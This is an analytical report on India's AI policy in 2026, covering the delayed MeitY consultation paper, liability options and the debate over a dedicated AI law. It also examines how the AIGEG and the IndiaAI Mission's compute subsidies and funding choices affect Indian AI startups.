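Liability was the hardest subject. SuperKalam reported that two legal experts were each drafting a framework for AI models. The frameworks could make developers liable only when they had been careless, but a victim would then have to show what a careful developer would have done, which would be hard without the company's test records. Or they could make developers liable for any harm their models cause, which would be simpler for victims but would include harm from uses the developers couldn't foresee. A compromise would be to presume that a developer was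 careless if it refused to show its records.

### The consultation paper

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said the paper would form the basis for regulation (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He called safety the most important point and deepfakes a "nuisance" that was becoming harder to recognise. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills and the inclusion of every section of society (The New Indian Express, 2026, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*).

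These subjects would need very different rules. The present system suits deepfakes fairly well, because somebody posts them and a platform can remove them. It doesn't suit psychological harm, because a lonely teenager may talk to a chatbot for months without either of them producing an illegal message. The law would have to deal with how companies design the product. Tewari has proposed something similar for children in his Online Child Safety Bill, which would make platforms anticipate risks and reduce them through design. It is a private member's bill, and such bills almost never become law in India, but MeitY could borrow the idea.

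Skills are an odd subject for a paper on regulation. A law could require employers to pay for retraining, but Vaishnaw didn't say he had this in mind. He may simply have wanted to reassure workers.

Vaishnaw also said a law alone couldn't regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" solution. The February rules are a simple example, as they combine a legal duty to label synthetic media with hidden data that lets a platform recognise it. This approach depends on the technology working, but people can often remove the hidden data by taking a screenshot or re-recording the sound. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may also be able to switch the marking off. The IndiaAI Mission is funding work on deepfake detection, according to IANS, but detectors also make mistakes, and a platform that relied on them could remove genuine recordings.

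On 8 October, Vaishnaw said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". He could have meant that companies should do so voluntarily, in which case the paper may not change much. He could also have meant that the law should hold them responsible when they fail, which would be a large change for model developers.

### Who is writing it, and why it is late

MeitY's own staff appear to be writing the paper. Vaishnaw said he would ask "the department" for it, and Anantam IAS reported in July that MeitY's cyber laws division was looking for gaps in the Information Technology Act, which is the natural first step in such a paper. The two legal experts may also be contributing, though they probably don't come from the AIGEG's expert committee, which has no seat for a lawyer.

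No official has said that the AIGEG or its expert committee is drafting the paper or has reviewed it. The group's role matters for the content because the Chief Economic Adviser could insist on a chapter about jobs if the group had to approve the paper, but he may not see it before publication if MeitY writes it alone. In daily work, the distinction may not mean much, since the two bodies share so many people with MeitY.

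On 23 October Vaishnaw promised the paper only in "the coming weeks", and his earlier deadline of 8 November passed without it. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. MeitY has not publicly explained the delay further, and there is no sign that it has published the paper since.

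The ministry's reason is plausible. Officials who began a chapter on cybersecurity in July would have had to revise it several times by December. But new models will keep coming out, so if MeitY waits for them to stop, it will never publish the paper. A consultation paper is meant to ask questions, so it doesn't have to be final. MeitY could publish what it has and ask specialists what the newest models change.

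The overdue copyright paper suggests there may also be simpler causes. The committee responsible for it works under a different ministry and was about eight months past its deadline in October. Writing rules for AI is difficult, and the government may not have enough people who can do it.

Even after the paper comes out, a law would be a long way off. The government would have to read the responses, write a bill, normally publish it for at least 30 days, get the cabinet's approval and take it through both houses of Parliament. An act before the end of 2027 would be quick by Indian standards.

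### One law, several amendments or voluntary promises

Supporters of a separate act include Vaishnaw and the lawyer Pavan Duggal, who argued in May that India's steps so far were not enough, according to Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026). Parliament's IT committee had also asked the government to explore comprehensive legislation. The supporters' best argument is that ministries could amend the rules for platforms, banks and hospitals for years without deciding what duties model developers have.

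An act would also make rules harder to challenge in court. A ministry's rules can't go beyond the act that authorises them. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a MeitY rule that let a government unit mark online reports about the government as false, partly because it went beyond the Information Technology Act. A developer could make a similar argument against rules that stretch "intermediary" to cover an AI model.

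The usual objection to an AI law is that legislation is too slow to keep up with AI, as the long wait for the data protection act shows. Parliament could reduce the problem by putting lasting matters in the act, such as who is liable and who may inspect a developer, and leaving technical standards to rules that a ministry can change in weeks. But that would give the ministry a lot of power, and companies and users would have to trust it to use that power carefully.

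Ravindran's committee preferred to amend existing laws where it found gaps, and the finance ministry's economists also opposed a single AI law. Most harms from AI are old harms such as fraud, libel and discrimination, and India already has laws and courts for them. Amendments can also be quick. MeitY published draft rules on synthetic media in October 2025, and they took effect four months later.

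However, those rules show the limits of this approach, because MeitY could make them quickly only by limiting them to intermediaries. To cover developers, it would have to ask Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act, which could take about as long as passing a new act. IAPP said in its July bulletin that the government might combine the two by putting AI provisions into its planned replacement for that act. This would avoid a separate bill, but the replacement has been in preparation for years.

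The committee's plan also included voluntary commitments, as an addition to existing law. The case for them is that developers know their models better than any official and can change a safety test overnight. But India's experience of companies policing themselves isn't encouraging. In the summer of 2026, investigators found paid advertisements with child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms. MeitY sent Meta a notice and the company then expressed regret, but later research found that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing, IAPP reported. Meta had strong reasons to remove this material, which is plainly illegal and harms its reputation. Companies have much less reason to keep voluntary commitments that cost them money and that nobody checks.

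A short act seems the best option, as long as it covers only what other laws can't. It could define developers and the businesses that use their models, divide liability between them, and make developers of the most capable models keep test records and report serious incidents. Banks, hospitals and social networks could stay under their present regulators. Parliament could exempt small firms from some of the paperwork.

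The AIGEG could publish guidelines under its second task without waiting for any of this. They could explain, with examples, when MeitY considers a chatbot an intermediary, and which authority users can take each kind of complaint to. The courts wouldn't have to agree, but developers would know the government's view, and a patient who followed a chatbot's invented drug dose would know where to complain.

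## What the group means for Indian AI startups

The AIGEG could affect a startup in four ways: by steering public money towards certain uses, by clarifying which rules apply, by getting regulators to open sandboxes, and by influencing what kinds of AI public bodies buy. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had done any of these. Startups already get cheap computing power and other help from the government, but through the IndiaAI Mission, which is two years older than the group.

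| | Who decides | Visible by December 2026 | Only expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | The IndiaAI Mission and MeitY; the group can suggest priorities | Subsidised processors, support for 20 AI models, pilot grants | Most funding going to health, farming and education |
| Rules | Parliament, MeitY and sector regulators; the group can issue non-binding guidelines | Rules on synthetic media; the Reserve Bank's guidance on models | An AI law; guidelines from the group |
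| Sandboxes | Sector regulators | The financial regulators' existing sandboxes | New sandboxes for risky AI |
| Government purchases | Each ministry, state or hospital; the group can classify uses | Pilots by winners of the mission's competitions | Purchases that follow the "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" classes |

The division is less clear in practice because the minister who chairs the group also oversees the mission. A founder may never find out whether a new funding priority came from the group or the ministry.

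### Cheap processors and a shortage of chips

The mission's subsidised price averages about 65 rupees an hour per processor. An hour on the widely used Nvidia H100 cost 92 rupees in July 2025, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. Data-centre companies own the processors and bid to supply them. After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was nearly 115 rupees an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so public money seems to cover a little over 40% of the cost.

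Startups share this capacity with the government. Of the first 190 projects the mission approved, 78 belonged to government bodies and 76 to startups and other small businesses, according to IANS (2026). By July the total had reached 237 projects with 9.3 million processor hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run 54 processors continuously for a month. But the 38,231 processors the mission had in March could supply all 9.3 million hours in about ten days. The 9.3 million hours may leave out the large allocations to companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on.

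A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" of the processors in India. The government therefore planned to encourage the suppliers to sell time on them to customers worldwide at commercial rates. Yet two weeks later, founders and investors complained in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that they couldn't get enough chips. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he was waiting three to six months for processors. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures said price wasn't the problem in a startup's first year, because cloud companies give new startups free credits.

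Both accounts can be true. Juspay, an established company, wants its own allocation of processors, and the robotics company CynLr, which also complained of waits, buys its cards, so time on a shared machine may not suit either of them. Some of the mission's cheapest processors are Intel chips, but developers have written much of their AI software for Nvidia's. The investors also have an interest, since their companies would gain if the government secured more chips. Ashish Taneja, who said a late card could set an engineering team back three months, runs the fund that backs CynLr.

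MeitY plans to respond to the weak uptake by buying processor time in advance and passing it on to applicants. The latest bidding round is for 10,000 more processors, and the ministry plans to buy five years of time on them. Buying every hour at the earlier average bid of 115 rupees would cost about 5,000 crore rupees (50 billion), more than the mission's whole computing budget, so it will presumably buy less time or cheaper chips. Guaranteed purchases would protect the suppliers, but if few startups apply, the government will have paid for processors that become outdated while idle.

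### Sarvam and the other chosen companies

The mission has also chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 large and 8 small. It had more than 500 proposals by July 2025, so at most about one in 25 succeeded. The developers keep the intellectual property, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, which lists several products already launched:

- **Sarvam AI** has two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).
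- **Gnani.AI** has a model that answers speech with speech.
- **BharatGen** has models for several Indian languages.
- **Avataar AI** has a model that generates video.

The IndiaAI Mission was choosing companies well before the group existed. On 30 May 2025, Vaishnaw announced three more startups that would build foundation models, according to PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). In April 2026, within days of the group's creation, the mission named ten startups for a programme to help them expand abroad, according to Rediff's *How IndiaAI Mission Is Helping AI Startups Scale Globally* (2026). It must have begun selecting them before the group was created.

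Sarvam is the best known of the chosen companies. In June its co-founder Pratyush Kumar joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies at a G7 meeting in France, where Sarvam was the only Indian company, according to IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026). The government may take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A $300 million funding round valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

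A government stake in Sarvam would let taxpayers share in the profits if the company does well. But the government would then own part of a company whose rules it writes, and it may have to regulate that company's competitors. The AIGEG could recommend that different officials manage the shares and draft the rules.

In November, Sarvam caused a dispute by announcing a service that would run open-weight models (models anyone can download), including several from China. Critics asked whether a company with preferential access to public processors should build a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the question legitimate but consider government policy more important. They argue that the government has backed selected champions without building the wider industry those companies need.

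Their criticism is also relevant to the officials' plan to concentrate funding on a few uses. Choosing a few teams makes sense for foundation models, which cost so much to train that spreading the money over hundreds of teams would probably produce nothing competitive. The case for concentrating funds is much weaker for applications, because small teams can build them cheaply and officials are badly placed to judge them in advance.

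### A hospital supplier and a bank supplier

The group's work could affect startups in very different ways, as two hypothetical companies show. One sells public hospitals software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The other sells banks AI that answers phone calls.

| | Hospital supplier | Bank supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured sectors | Health is one, so grants and trials are more likely | Banking is not one, so it depends on investors and customers |
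| A "deploy" class | Could persuade cautious hospitals to buy | Would help with marketing, but banks would still run their own checks |
| A "pilot" class | Could leave it with small trials and little income | Would matter little to a private bank that is ready to buy |
| A "defer" class | Could close most of its market | Would not ban the product, but could worry state-owned banks and investors |
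| A future AI law | Could settle who pays for a missed tumour | Could require a human alternative for callers |

The hospital supplier has more to gain from public support but also depends on it more. Cheap processors alone wouldn't help it much. Suppose it needs 10,000 hours on H100s to train its software. It would pay 9.2 lakh rupees (920,000) at the mission's July 2025 price of 92 rupees an hour, compared with 14 lakh at the lowest bid of about 140 rupees. The saving of 4.8 lakh is roughly a junior programmer's annual salary.

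A hospital contract is worth far more, but waiting for one could ruin the company. Suppose it spends 20 lakh rupees a month and has 2.4 crore (24 million) in the bank, enough for a year. A trial takes nine months, and the hospital then needs six more to organise a tender. Even with a grant of 50 lakh, the most that the mission's new cancer programme offers each team, the money would last only two and a half months longer and run out two weeks before the company could win the contract. The group could help by setting a deadline for deciding what happens after each trial, even if the decision is to stop.

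The bank supplier can sell without waiting for a ministry, but its customers will want the documents and audit rights that the Reserve Bank's guidance calls for. A small Indian company may agree to these terms more readily than a large foreign developer, which would give it an advantage. But a company that has built its product on a foreign model can't hand over documents that the model's developer keeps secret.

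It could partly avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own processors. It would also avoid the usual pricing of the big AI companies, which charge for each piece of text a model reads or writes. But it would have to join the queue for processors that Lalwani described. If it chose a Chinese model, some banks might refuse the product on security grounds.

A sandbox would help the bank supplier sooner, because the Reserve Bank could add a trial of AI phone agents to its existing sandbox without waiting for a new law. For X-ray software, the drug regulator or the health ministry would have to take the lead. A sandbox could reduce the paperwork for that software but should leave the checks that protect patients almost unchanged.

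### What small companies want

In the remarks Business Standard quoted in October, founders and investors talked about chips, power and money, not the AIGEG. The fullest public response from small developers is *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT's letter of 16 July to the group's chair and vice-chair. ACT is an international lobby group that says it represents small technology companies, though Apple has provided much of its funding in the past. It opposes broad new regulation and has an interest in lighter duties for its members.

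ACT strongly supports a central body for AI policy. Such a body would appeal to small companies. PracticeMock's *Vishleshan for Regulatory Exams 27th April 2026* (2026), an exam-preparation site's commentary on a Mint article about startups, lists four sets of rules that a health AI startup faces, with no single authority to resolve conflicts between them. The commentary overstates the problem, since one of the four, the Clinical Establishments Act, mainly concerns hospitals and clinics. But a founder without a lawyer may not know that, and even a non-binding AIGEG guide to which authority enforces which rules would help.

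PracticeMock also suggested judging whether the group was serious by whether it published criteria for its three classes within 90 days. The group had published none when that period ended in July. A delay hurts startups more than it hurts the ministry, because investors may put off funding a company until they know whether its product will be legal or eligible for public contracts. Still, a rushed classification that officials had to reverse six months later could do more damage than a late one.

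ACT's main concern is the cost of compliance, which can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose the invented bank supplier earns 4 crore rupees (40 million) a year and spends 40 lakh, or 10% of its revenue, on documents, security audits and legal advice. A competitor with a thousand times the revenue might spend ten times as much on the same work, which would be 0.1% of its revenue.

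Even if a future law exempted small companies from some of its requirements, a bank would still demand the documents in its contract with a startup, because the Reserve Bank's guidance applies to the bank. Standard contract terms for AI suppliers would cut the cost more reliably, because the startup could use the same set of documents for every bank. ACT similarly wants Indian guidance to match international standards so that companies can "build once" and sell in several countries.

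Sandboxes can also favour large companies. ACT warned that entry criteria, timelines and reporting duties could shut out small ones, and wrote that flexibility "should reduce friction, not relocate it". A company with five employees can't spare someone to write weekly reports to a regulator. The regulator could reserve some places for small firms and ask only for a short report at the end and immediate notice of anything that harms a customer.

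ACT wants liability law to place duties on whoever is best able to reduce a risk. This is reasonable, but it wouldn't always favour startups. If a startup's phone agent gives a bank customer the wrong account balance, the startup may be responsible because it connected the model to the bank's records, even though it didn't build the model.

NASSCOM, which has called for practical rules, represents both startups and large IT companies. A startup that automates calls could supply those companies or take business from them, so NASSCOM may find it easier to argue for lighter rules in general than for special treatment of small firms.

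### Too few companies that prepare data

The Economic Survey found that startups specialising in curating training data have yet to emerge at scale in India, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council*. Cheap processors don't replace the work of these startups, which collect data, remove errors and private details, and label the data so that a model can learn from it.

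The hospital supplier would soon run into this shortage. Labelling 20,000 X-rays at two minutes each would take a radiologist 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work, and hospitals can hardly spare radiologists. A data company could have the X-rays labelled once and sell them to several developers, as long as the hospitals and the law allowed it. The bank supplier would need recordings of callers who switch between Hindi and English, but banks can't freely share those with an outside company.

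In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the mission should spend more on data and less on computing power. Processors get cheaper and go out of date, he writes, while India's many languages give it an advantage that other countries can't easily buy. The autumn's chip shortage weakens his point about processors, since a long-term fall in prices doesn't help a company that needs a processor this month. His case for data is stronger. Foreign companies have little reason to pay for recordings of an Indian language with few speakers, so public money could produce data that nobody else would collect.

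Companies that prepare data would also need customers. The mission could provide some by paying for datasets as it does for processor time. The AIGEG has good reason to recommend this, because renting more processors won't help the hospital supplier pass the group's data test.
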